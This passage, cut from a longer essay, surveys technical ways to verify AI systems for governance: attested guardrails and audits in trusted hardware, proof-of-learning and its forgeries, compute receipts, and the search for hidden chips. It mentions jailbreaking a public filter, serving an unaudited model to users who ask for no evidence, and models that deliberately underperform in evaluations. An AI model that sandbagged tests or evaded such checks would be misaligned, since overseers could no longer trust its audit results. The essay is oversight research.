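Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a particular server is where its provider claims it is. This is closer to what oversight needs because the witnesses don't have to work for the operator. However, each processor requires a visit, which according to the essay probably won't scale to large networks. A visit also shows only where a server was that day. DDRop requires only brief access, so inspectors would need to know that nobody had opened the server between visits. Seals and cameras under the inspectors' control might show this, but they would bring back some of the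 burden that remote attestation was supposed to remove. Proof of Cloud plans to add continuous monitoring, but it was using only human witnesses when the essay appeared.

Google's TPU 8tx would be a good test of these ideas. TechRadar reports that select customers will be able to house the chip in their own data centres, and that a Google executive has argued that the technology lowers the risk of data centre operators reaching sensitive data. A developer could then place its model's weights on hardware in a customer's building and rely on AMD's processor to attest the machine. But the customer would have the physical access that AMD excludes from its threat model. Google had not published key security details when it announced the chip, so the design may include further protections.

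### More operators or better chips

One way to rely less on any single building is to have several operators run the same computation and compare results. The Ritual essay points out that this helps with correctness but harms secrecy. Suppose each of $N$ operators has a probability $p$ of being compromised, independently of the others. A false result can escape notice only if all of them are compromised, while a secret they all hold leaks if any one of them is:

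$$P(\text{false result}) \le p^N, \qquad P(\text{leak}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With three operators and $p = 5$ per cent, the chance of an undetected false result is at most about 1 in 8,000, but the chance of a leak rises to 14 per cent. An AI developer would probably accept this leak risk for a small test program and refuse it for its most valuable weights. The calculation fails if one government can compel all three operators, because their failures are then not independent.

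The longer-term remedy is hardware that outsiders can examine. Gloria Z considers this the most important problem for TEEs in governance and points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips. Some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Experts can look for mistakes in a published design, but they also need a way to check that the factory built the chip to that design.

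Researchers are working on keys that a chip regenerates from tiny physical variations in its silicon instead of storing them. Probing such a chip tends to destroy the variations, and therefore the key. According to the Ritual essay, a signing chip based on this idea would take a four-year research programme, and a complete open TEE still needs a feasibility study. AMD is adding tamper resistance to some of its products (Amir, 2026), but apparently to its Versal programmable chips and not to the server processors that run SEV-SNP. Servers that developers install in the meantime will keep the exclusions they were sold with.

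## Attested guardrails and audits of AI models

Even an untampered chip reports only what it loaded. In AI oversight, that is often a safety filter or a test, and people would like to conclude from the report that the AI system is safe. Several research groups have built systems that attest to these checks since 2024. Some also published how well the filter worked or how the model scored, which makes it possible to estimate how much weaker the claim "the check ran" is than "the system is safe".

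### A public filter around a private agent

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent as a Telegram bot and says that a guardrail checks all of the agent's inputs, actions and responses. Users have to trust that claim. The developer could publish the whole agent for inspection, but its instructions may be a trade secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the agent and the guardrail together in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and publishing only the guardrail.

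The public part is a program $f$, which contains the filter and handles every message between the agent and the outside world. The TEE measures $f$ as it loads. The developer then adds the private agent, which doesn't change the measurement. When a user sends a message $x$, $f$ runs the agent under the filter, returns a response $r$ and asks the platform for a signed report. The report contains the measurement $m$ and a commitment to the message and the response:

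$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$$

| Part of the report | What a user can conclude | What the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | The TEE loaded this version of $f$, including the filter's settings | Someone has read the published code and computed the same measurement |
| $d$ | $f$ received $x$ and produced $r$, and nobody changed either afterwards | The published code computes $d$ as described |
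| Signature | A genuine TEE produced the report | Amazon, whose Nitro system measures the code and guards the key |

None of this includes the filter's verdict, which a user has to infer from the source code. If $f$ cannot release a response that the filter rejected, and $r$ came from $f$, then the filter did not reject $r$. Few users of a Telegram bot will read the code, and Jin and colleagues expect most to rely on the community's judgement of which filters are good.

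### What stays unmeasured

The researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate software tools. The agent is unmeasured by design but runs in the same TEE as the filter. If a flaw in $f$ let the agent run its own commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the filter without changing $m$. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions, not code, after the measurement. This reduces the risk, but $f$ must still be free of such flaws.

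A larger gap is that $m$ covers the code that requests a safety classification but not the model that produces it. That model was Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and it ran outside the TEE. The program sent the text to OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models, and acted on the answer. The agent's own model, GPT-5.1, was also an outside service. The program can check that it has reached the real OpenRouter but not which weights produced the answer, so every report would remain valid even if the service switched to a weaker model.

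Jin and colleagues disclose this and let the verifier decide whether to trust the outside services. They are less careful in their introduction, where they promise that users can confirm that the "exact guardrail" ran. In this setup, users can confirm only the exact code around the guardrail.

In their demonstration, a user asks the Telegram bot whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the bot advises against it and offers an attestation. In this version $d$ covers only the response, so the proof shows that the measured program produced this advice, but not what the user asked. The bot's message also includes the line "tee_verified: true", which is only the agent's own statement. A user who wants evidence has to request the full report and check its signature.

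### Tampering, delay and cost

To test the software, the researchers changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. The tests did not cover a hostile agent or a substituted outside model, which the checks were not designed to catch.

Running the agent in the TEE added 34 per cent to latency on average, and between 25 and 38 per cent to individual steps. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second and checking it about five milliseconds, which is hardly noticeable in a chat. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small one that could run the agent without a TEE. That is roughly $140 a month instead of $8, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

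Those figures would be much worse with Llama Guard inside the TEE. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran an ordinary Llama model of the same size, eight billion parameters, in a Nitro TEE. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second because Nitro's TEEs have no graphics processor. A filter writes much less than a chatbot, but it still has to read all the text it checks.

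### Valid proofs for unsafe responses

Jin and colleagues also measured Llama Guard's accuracy on messages from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The filter caught 54% of the unsafe content (a recall of 0.54). They do not state whether they scored users' prompts or the agent's responses. If the figure holds for responses, about 46 of every 100 unsafe responses would pass the filter, each with a valid proof.

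A user who receives a proof would rather know how likely it is that this particular response is unsafe. That depends on how common unsafe responses were to begin with. Let $u$ be that share, $R = 0.54$ the recall on unsafe content, and $S = 0.89$ the share of safe content that the filter correctly let through. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{(1-R)\,u}{(1-R)\,u + S\,(1-u)}$$

The published figures imply that about 22 per cent of the test messages were unsafe. Of those that passed the filter, 13 per cent were unsafe. For a service where one response in 100 is unsafe, the formula gives about one in 190 after filtering. The filter roughly halves the risk, which is useful but much less than most people would expect from a cryptographic proof that a guardrail is in place.

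The second filter, a fact-checker called Loki, missed 19 per cent of the false answers and rejected 39 per cent of the true ones.

All these figures apply only if nobody picked the messages to get past the filter. But users can check $m$ only if the filter is public, so a dishonest developer can study it too. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users after its developer jailbreaks the filter by finding ways to make it approve what it should reject. Against such a developer, recall could be far below 0.54 even though every proof would still be valid. Jin and colleagues warn that their system "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

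### Tying a test score to a model

A filter checks one response at a time. An audit tests the model in advance, and several groups have used TEEs to show that a published score really belongs to a particular model. Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a procedure for an auditor and a model provider who do not trust each other:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the provider may first compress it there by storing its weights less precisely. The TEE signs the digests of both versions.
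2. The provider sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score with a signed report in a transparency log.
3. When a user opens a session, another TEE fetches the reports from the log and compares the digest of the model it has loaded. If they don't match, it shuts down. Otherwise it signs each response together with the prompt, the model's digest and the score.

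The provider never sees the test questions and so cannot train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights. The report from the second step has the form

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\ H(M),\ H(T),\ s\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $T$ the test's code and questions, and $s$ the score. At least, this is how the paper's text describes it. In the listing of the protocol, the signed data include the two digests but not the score, which the TEE publishes separately. This is presumably a slip, but a programmer who followed the listing literally would leave the score unsigned.

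In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) had already produced similar reports for small classifiers, such as one that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They wanted to make model cards verifiable, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training, accuracy and limits. Readers normally have to trust the developer's claims. Measuring and signing added less than 0.4 per cent to the time an accuracy test took.

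Much of the same group extended the method to language models in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). They used a server with Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100, so the signed evidence also covers the GPU's own report. With the questions loaded into protected memory, signing the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, added 1 to 2.5 per cent to the running time. The baseline server already used TDX, so this figure excludes any time added by TDX itself.

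They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, the tool that Cremers and colleagues used on WPA2. The analysis treats the protected virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit. Their threat model, like Intel's, excludes physical attacks.

The Cambridge prototype was much slower. It ran Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each benchmark:

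| Setup | Correct answers (MMLU) | Toxic responses (ToxicChat) | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, TEE | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Compressed model, same number of cores, no TEE | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Compressed model, same hourly price, no TEE | 48.6% | 1.7% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Uncompressed model, GPU | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

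Schnabl and colleagues conclude that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU. But by their own prices, that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without a TEE, and the ratio with the TEE is about 48. They expected a protected GPU to lower the ratio to perhaps five, and later results with the H100 suggest that this was realistic.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

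In the third step of the Cambridge design, the TEE that serves the public will not run a model without a matching report. This addresses a problem that most attested tests leave open, which is whether the public gets the model that was tested. It does not cover users whose answers come from outside that TEE. A provider could send every session that asks for evidence to the audited model and everyone else to a different one.

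Compression weakens the link further. Schnabl and colleagues allow a provider to have the compressed version audited and then serve the full one, on the grounds that the first audit is "a valid approximation" of the second. Their measurements give this limited support. On MMLU the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points. On toxicity the difference was tiny, 12 bad responses out of 500 against 13, but with so few cases the standard error of each rate is

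$$\sqrt{\frac{0.024 \times 0.976}{500}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. A sample of this size could easily miss a real difference of one point, which would be a large change in a rate of about 2.4 per cent.

Compression may also be hard to avoid for the largest commercial models, which need many GPUs. In his talk *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan lists the restriction to a single CPU and GPU among the limitations of the two systems he helped to develop.

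Asokan also describes a more mundane way the link can break. Regulators will often want to combine reports, such as one on the make-up of a dataset and another on the model a company trained with it. Even when everyone has been honest, the digests may not match if the company cleaned the data in between or the two reports used different hash functions. His group added two further kinds of report to connect them. Without these, a verifier could not tell an honest mismatch from a substitution.

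Attesting every answer also takes time. In the experiments with small classifiers, the hardware needed around 30 milliseconds to sign, up to 40 times as long as the prediction. Duddu and colleagues therefore suggest attesting a key once and signing each answer with that key in software. They put the remaining overhead at between 0.17 and 1.17 per cent, and Asokan repeats the range, but the times in the same table give an overhead of between 17 and 117 per cent. For language models, hashing the weights adds the most time, and it took Chantasantitam and colleagues 27 seconds for the Llama model. A single report for a session of 50 prompts added about 11 per cent to the total time with that model, and less with two smaller ones.

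### Who chooses the test?

In *Laminator*, the company whose model is being tested supplies the test data. The hardware report contains the data's digest, so the company can't later claim to have used different data, but it can still choose an easy set. Duddu and colleagues therefore want an outside body to certify that the data suit the purpose. A verifier who receives only the hardware report should treat the score as the result of a test the company chose for itself.

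In the Cambridge design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand. This is clearly better for oversight, but the public sees a score and a digest, not the questions. The secrecy is hard to avoid because developers can train on a published test. Outsiders therefore have to trust the regulator's judgement of a test they cannot read.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), a system from Nokia Bell Labs, issues certificates that companies could show to regulators in place of an inspection by human auditors. The owner of a model or dataset uploads the code that examines it. *CACTEE* requires this code to be public, so a regulator can see what it measures. It also assumes that the owner does not collude with whoever runs the certification service. That assumption may be reasonable for two companies trading a dataset, but a large AI developer might well run the service itself.

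Even with an agreed test, a company could gain by leaving out hard questions. Hashing the whole file first does not rule this out if the questions stay on an unprotected disk, where someone could change them between the hashing and the test. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record $d_i$, together with its position $i$, as the program reads it, and multiply the results in a finite field:

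$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i)$$

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read the records in random order and still get the expected value. A missing, repeated or altered record changes the result. With this method, signing an MMLU score added 8 to 11 per cent to the running time. The check works only if the program is supposed to read each record exactly once and the verifier has the correct value to compare against.

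The company may also choose which run to report. In the Cambridge results, the three rows for the compressed model show toxicity rates of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. If a regulator required a rate below 2 per cent, the same model would have failed twice and passed once. To prevent this kind of cherry-picking with single responses, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers issue nonces that expire or ask for the record of a whole session. For test scores they recommend a timestamp, which does not reveal earlier runs.

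### Does the score measure the risk?

Schnabl and colleagues describe their three benchmarks as AI safety benchmarks. One is MMLU, which tests knowledge, and another tests how well a model summarises news articles. Only the third, ToxicChat, concerns harmful output. About 1.8 per cent of its prompts are jailbreak attempts, or about nine in a sample of 500, and a small classifier determined which responses counted as toxic. This is enough for a prototype meant to show that the procedure works. But they write in their abstract that users can "verify interaction with a compliant AI model", and "compliant" would mean little to a regulator without a much better test.

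The score also depends on how the program treats unreadable answers. On MMLU, the compressed model in the TEE got 51.4 per cent if they counted as wrong and 57.4 per cent if the program ignored them. A valid report could contain either number. The report would include the digest of the scoring code, so an auditor could find out which rule applied, but a reader who saw only the score could not.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, gives the clearest list of what attestation leaves open. He proposes that a public agency run a language model in a TEE to help assess grant applications, and that the TEE sign a record of the application, the model, the scoring rubric and the result. He reports no experiments, but his five reservations carry over to safety audits quite well:

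| Open question in grant evaluation | Counterpart in a safety audit |
|---|---|
| Is the approved model any good at judging? | Does the filter or classifier catch what it should? |
| Does the rubric use sensible criteria? | Do the benchmark and the pass mark reflect the danger? |
| Did the training data bias the model? | Did the model see the test questions, or similar ones, in training? |
| Are the chip and its maker's keys sound? | The same |
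| Did the agency's software remove all hidden instructions from the application? | Does the test include the inputs that real attackers would use? |

Only the fourth question is about the hardware. On the first, Bicakci writes that a poor model, consistently applied, will produce "attestable but poor evaluations". The laboratory behind *Laminator* had made the same point about its own method, writing that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". In its example, a report can show that a company used a privacy technique in training, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly.

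Bicakci slightly overstates the guarantee when he writes that attestation certifies that the right model "processed the unmodified input". In his design, software outside the TEE first strips hidden text from the application, because an applicant could use such text to give the model instructions. The signed record contains one hash from before this cleaning and one from after. An auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to find out whether it changed anything of substance.

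He also asks who keeps the reference values. If the agency writes its own list of approved models and rubrics, it has a conflict of interest, so he would prefer a regulator or an independent body to hold the list. An AI developer that publishes the approved measurement of its own safety filter has the same conflict, because it could later approve a weaker version and the new reports would match the new measurement.

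A model might also behave differently during a test than in use. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Even conclusive proof that the served model is the one tested would not reveal this behavior.

### One kind of false advertising

The best defence of these systems is that their designers set out to solve a smaller problem. Jin and colleagues were concerned with developers who falsely claim to run a filter, or who secretly run a weakened copy. Today users cannot tell such a developer from an honest one, because both can make the same statement. With attestation, a developer who leaves out the filter's code cannot produce a valid report for the response, whether or not the filter is any good.

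It also makes the filter's weaknesses easier to discuss. A user who is told that a bot calls Llama Guard 3, and not just that it has "advanced safety protections", can find out that this filter missed 46 per cent of the unsafe content in one test, and may prefer a bot with a better filter. For this to work, the user has to trust the outside service that runs the filter, or the developer has to move the filter into the TEE.

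Users may read more into a valid proof than it supports. Jin and colleagues raise this concern and propose that verifiers accept proofs only for filters that the research community considers best practice. That would help against weak filters but would help less against a developer who has studied a good one. Somebody would also have to keep the list of accepted filters up to date.

The most useful feature of attested audits may be that they help users challenge the audit itself. In the Cambridge design, a user who gets a harmful response also gets a signed record that ties it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. The user can take this record to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something, and the provider cannot claim that the response came from another model. Schnabl and colleagues mention a related use in court, where the operator of a self-driving car could show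 after an accident that the model driving it had passed its audit. The injured party could use the same record to question why the model had passed.

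## Receipts for training runs and computing power

An attested audit describes a finished model, but some rules depend on how the developer made it, such as which data and how much computing power the developer used. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, so a regulator can't simply repeat the training to check the developer's account.

### Proof-of-learning

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, calculates which changes to the weights would reduce its errors on them, and makes those changes. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers save the weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints, and record which examples went into each batch. A verifier can then load a checkpoint $W_t$, repeat the next $k$ steps with the recorded batches, and compare its own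 result $W'_{t+k}$ with the developer's next checkpoint. It accepts if

$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a tolerance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because the same computation can give different results on different chips. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash et al., 2026) gives a calculation that comes to 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another. These differences build up over a training run, so two honest runs end with different weights.

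Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to let a model's owner check work done on strangers' computers. Both uses fail if forging a training record takes little work. They concluded that a forger would have to do at least as much work as honest training takes, based on a mathematical argument about one way of forging a record and experiments on several others.

The conclusion did not hold. Another group published a counterexample. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that the counterexample worked only under lax settings, but that the problem was worse than it suggested: false records could pass verification under a range of settings, with a fraction of the computation the earlier forgeries needed. The seven people who wrote the original paper also wrote this one, with one other co-author.

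One weakness was the tolerance, which had to be loose enough to accept honest developers but tight enough to reject invented steps. Nobody has a model of hardware noise precise enough to show where to set it. To save effort, the verifier also checked only the largest changes to the weights, so the prover's own records determined what was checked. Nor could anyone prove that inventing a training history for finished weights is hard. That question depends on unsolved problems in machine learning theory, and Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version would have to wait for better theory. The original argument addressed only the forgeries its designers had thought of, as did the argument for the group authentication scheme that Mitchell examined.

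### Which data went in

A regulator usually cares more about what a training run consisted of than about whether the developer did the work. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls evidence of what went into a run a proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the dataset, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then runs tests that the developer should pass with high probability if and only if the dataset in the transcript is the one that produced the model. The tests must also require much less computation than the training did, which rules out repeating the whole run.

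A signed statement takes far less computation to produce. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one that lists digests of the datasets and settings, the code version, and the type of chip, and binds them to the digest of the finished model file. Users can then confirm that the statement belongs to the file they downloaded. But a developer can leave a forbidden dataset off the list and still sign the statement, so somebody still has to compare it with the training itself.

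### Sealed records and random checks

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also re-runs selected steps but changes how the auditor selects them. The system is built for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to a hash of each step's record during training and seals the whole set at the end. The auditor draws steps at random only after the records are sealed, so the provider can no longer alter the records of the steps about to be checked. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, replays the training up to that step and compares the result with the sealed record.

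If $b$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor picks $s$ of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-b}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of finding a false one is 41 per cent if ten steps are false, 23 per cent if five are, and 5 per cent if one is. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200. Random checks can therefore catch a provider who skips much of the work, but they will probably miss one who alters a single step. This matters because, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off.

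Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by checking more of the steps whose reported figures looked unusual. In tests on a model with seven billion parameters, the unusual group contained 9 of the 15 steps with a wrong learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights) but only 1 of the 15 steps that the provider had skipped. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests with wrong learning rates but raised it by 38 per cent in a test with skipped steps. The savings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that sealing a record does not make it true, and the figures that guide the search come from the provider.

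*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for scientists on small networks, and statistics alone did even worse there. None of the statistical detectors could tell an invented run with genuine-looking statistics from an honest one, and only re-running segments exposed it. The full procedure took the verifier 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model. That is practical for networks of at most 500,000 parameters, but it fails the requirement that checking should take much less work than training.

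### Exact replay

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed the tolerance. Their software fixes the order of every addition, derives each random number from its position in a list, and feeds in the data in the same order regardless of how many machines take part. An NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip and an ordinary processor then produce results that match to the last bit, so a verifier can reject any difference. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single computer, and the plan is for many volunteers to cover the whole run between them.

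They write that the run ends in a single hash which "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared. The hash identifies one history, but to show that the history is true, someone has to replay the training steps. There are roughly 85,000 of them at the batch size used for most of the run.

The method also needs far more computing resources than ordinary software. Donaghy and colleagues put the figure at about five times as much, but this leaves out the hashing that the actual run did at every step. With hashing included, their measurements give a factor of 6.7. A company training a leading model would be very unlikely to accept that for a whole run, though it might for a short, sensitive part.

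A developer would refuse to publish its data and checkpoints. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested that the developer initially hand over only hashes of its transcripts. The developer and inspectors would then run the checks on a computing cluster that both trust, and the inspectors would never see the raw data. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid disclosure without such a cluster, but they are still too slow for large training runs.

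### Adding up receipts

All these methods check a run that the developer has declared. They can't rule out undeclared runs, which is necessary to enforce a rule such as "nobody may train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations". Proposals for such rules rely on compute accounting. If permitted work accounts for everything that a data centre's chips could have done, no capacity was left for a forbidden run.

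*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware designed for this purpose, called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. When several chips train a model together, each guarantee processor signs a receipt for the number of operations its chip contributed to an intermediate result, and the receipt travels with that result. Other guarantee processors add up the receipts. The last one can report just that the model took fewer operations than some limit, so the regulator learns neither the exact number nor anything else about the training.

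For a negative claim, the developer collects receipts for all work on all its chips, including receipts for the time when they stood idle. If $C$ is the total capacity and $r_i$ is the capacity that receipt $i$ accounts for, the unexplained remainder is

$$U = C - \sum_i r_i$$

The developer has to show that none of the receipts belongs to a forbidden run and that $U$ is too small to hide one.

Adding up the computing power used to make a model is difficult. Two models can share an intermediate result, so the receipts must record where each operation went to prevent double counting. Computing power can also enter a model through its training data. If a developer trains a small model on text that a much larger one wrote, the small model benefits from operations that its receipts don't include. Petrie and colleagues think such problems are probably solvable. The enclosure may be harder to get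 right, since it would have to withstand attacks by a state that has the chip, and the makers of today's protected processors don't promise that level of protection.

### An auditor's sum

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and an auditor examines a period of 30 days. The chips could have performed at most

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{25}$$

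operations. If the receipts account for 95 per cent of this, about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations remain unexplained.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. A US order with similar reporting duties lasted from 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

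The unexplained remainder is about an eighth of the EU threshold. Even if a single secret run had used all of it, that run could not have crossed the threshold within the month. For a threshold $T$, the receipts must cover a share of the capacity greater than

$$1 - \frac{T}{C}$$

which is only 61 per cent here. But a training run doesn't have to end with the auditor's month. If the same gap recurs every month, a secret run would reach $10^{25}$ operations in just under eight months. Over a full year, the receipts would have to cover about 97 per cent of the capacity.

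A secret run could also start from a model the developer has already declared. If that model took $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the unexplained capacity would be enough to train it past the threshold. It is therefore safer for the auditor to add the unexplained capacity to the largest declared run and compare the total with the threshold.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed treaty limits on training that range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The unexplained part of a single month would be enough to violate the lowest of these limits, so receipts that support the developer's claim under European law would not support it under a treaty with that limit.

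Chips also never reach their full speed in practice. In tests by Donaghy and colleagues, well-optimized ordinary software used between 27 and 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity. If receipts counted only operations, even an honest company would leave more than half of its capacity unexplained. The receipts would also have to record chip-hours, and the auditor would need to know how fast each job should have run. Otherwise, a developer could hide one job inside another that seemed slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating that speed among the unsolved research problems.

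### Designs and prototypes

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for treaties between rival states. They think that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that using several would guard against the failure of any one. One layer uses security features built into the AI chips. Two use separate devices, which are taps on the network cables between chips and sensors that measure things like power use. Auditors would compare the data from these devices with the declared work, and they can add some of the devices to existing chips without having to trust those chips. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

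*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for one such device, which would hash all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. An optical splitter on the auditor's cable would let the operator see that only hashes reach the auditor. The auditor could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 picks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The device would not prevent a secret run, but would make it hard to send the results out over the network.

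Ansari rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use. On-chip counting of operations, proofs of training and FlexHEG are all in the category for ideas that are technically plausible but need research and have no working prototype. That rating now seems a little too harsh for proofs of training, since the systems from later in 2026 run, though only on small or medium-sized models.

| Evidence | What it could show | State in 2026 |
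|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chip-hours a customer used | In use, but each company sees only its own customers |
| Counters on NVIDIA's H100 chip | How many operations a chip performed | In use for debugging, not secure against the chip's owner |
| Replay of randomly chosen steps | That a declared fine-tuning run happened as described | Prototype for a model with seven billion parameters |
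| Exact replay | That a declared training run happened as described | One public model with 1.6 billion parameters |
| Gateway that hashes network traffic | That traffic matches the declared work | Detailed design, not built |
| FlexHEG | Signed receipts for all work on a chip | Design, no working prototype |
| Inspections | That chips are where the owner says they are | Possible now |

The receipts in the auditor's sum therefore don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. A government that wanted to verify an agreement this year would have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies.

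### Chips that sign nothing

The auditor's calculation starts from the 10,000 chips the developer declared. If the developer owns another 2,000 at an undisclosed site, the result is the same. The auditor expects no receipts from those chips, so none are missing, and better cryptography would not help.

Baker and colleagues treat hidden work in a known data centre and work in a hidden data centre as separate problems. A violator will choose whichever is easier to get away with, so a regime is about as strong as the weaker of its two defences. If auditors would catch 95 per cent of violations in known data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, raising the 95 to 99 would achieve almost nothing. Much technical work still leaves out hidden hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues state that it is outside the scope of their design.

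An inventory of chips is the obvious place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips with no known owner. Epoch AI had traced only about 15 per cent of the chips to specific data centres, although it had looked only for large data centres.

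New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors, three firms make the specialized memory they need, and one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could register every chip before it left. If this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement came into force.

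Whether that search succeeds depends on the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is usually recognisable in satellite images. This estimate rests on one analysis, in which the method found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it, although intelligence agencies may be able to do better than published research.

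An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would match the data centre in the auditor's calculation. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, it would reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in about a month. A site a tenth of that size, which satellites would probably miss, would take just under ten months.

Inspectors could already visit such a site if they knew where it was, but they can't search every building that has large air conditioners. They need a tip from someone who works there, has delivered equipment or has seen the electricity bill. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them one of the layers closest to being ready. How well they work depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are. Small sites, which satellites are most likely to miss, also need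 fewer staff and so have fewer potential informants.

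## Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models

For work that a developer declares, a zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chips, but producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the model. Zero-knowledge proofs also can't detect hidden chips.

### The exact statement

Suppose a lab publishes a short string $c$ that stands for its model, and later tells a regulator that the model gave output $y$ on input $x$. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a finished model) supports this statement:

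$$\text{The prover knows } w \text{ and } s \text{ such that } \mathrm{Com}(w,s)=c \ \text{ and } \ C(w,x)=y$$

Here $w$ is the set of weights, $s$ a secret random number, $\mathrm{Com}$ a commitment function and $C$ a circuit. Because $c$ is a commitment, the lab cannot find other weights that fit it, and nobody can work out $w$ from it. The random number prevents an outsider with a stolen copy of the weights from confirming that the copy is genuine, which a plain digest would allow.

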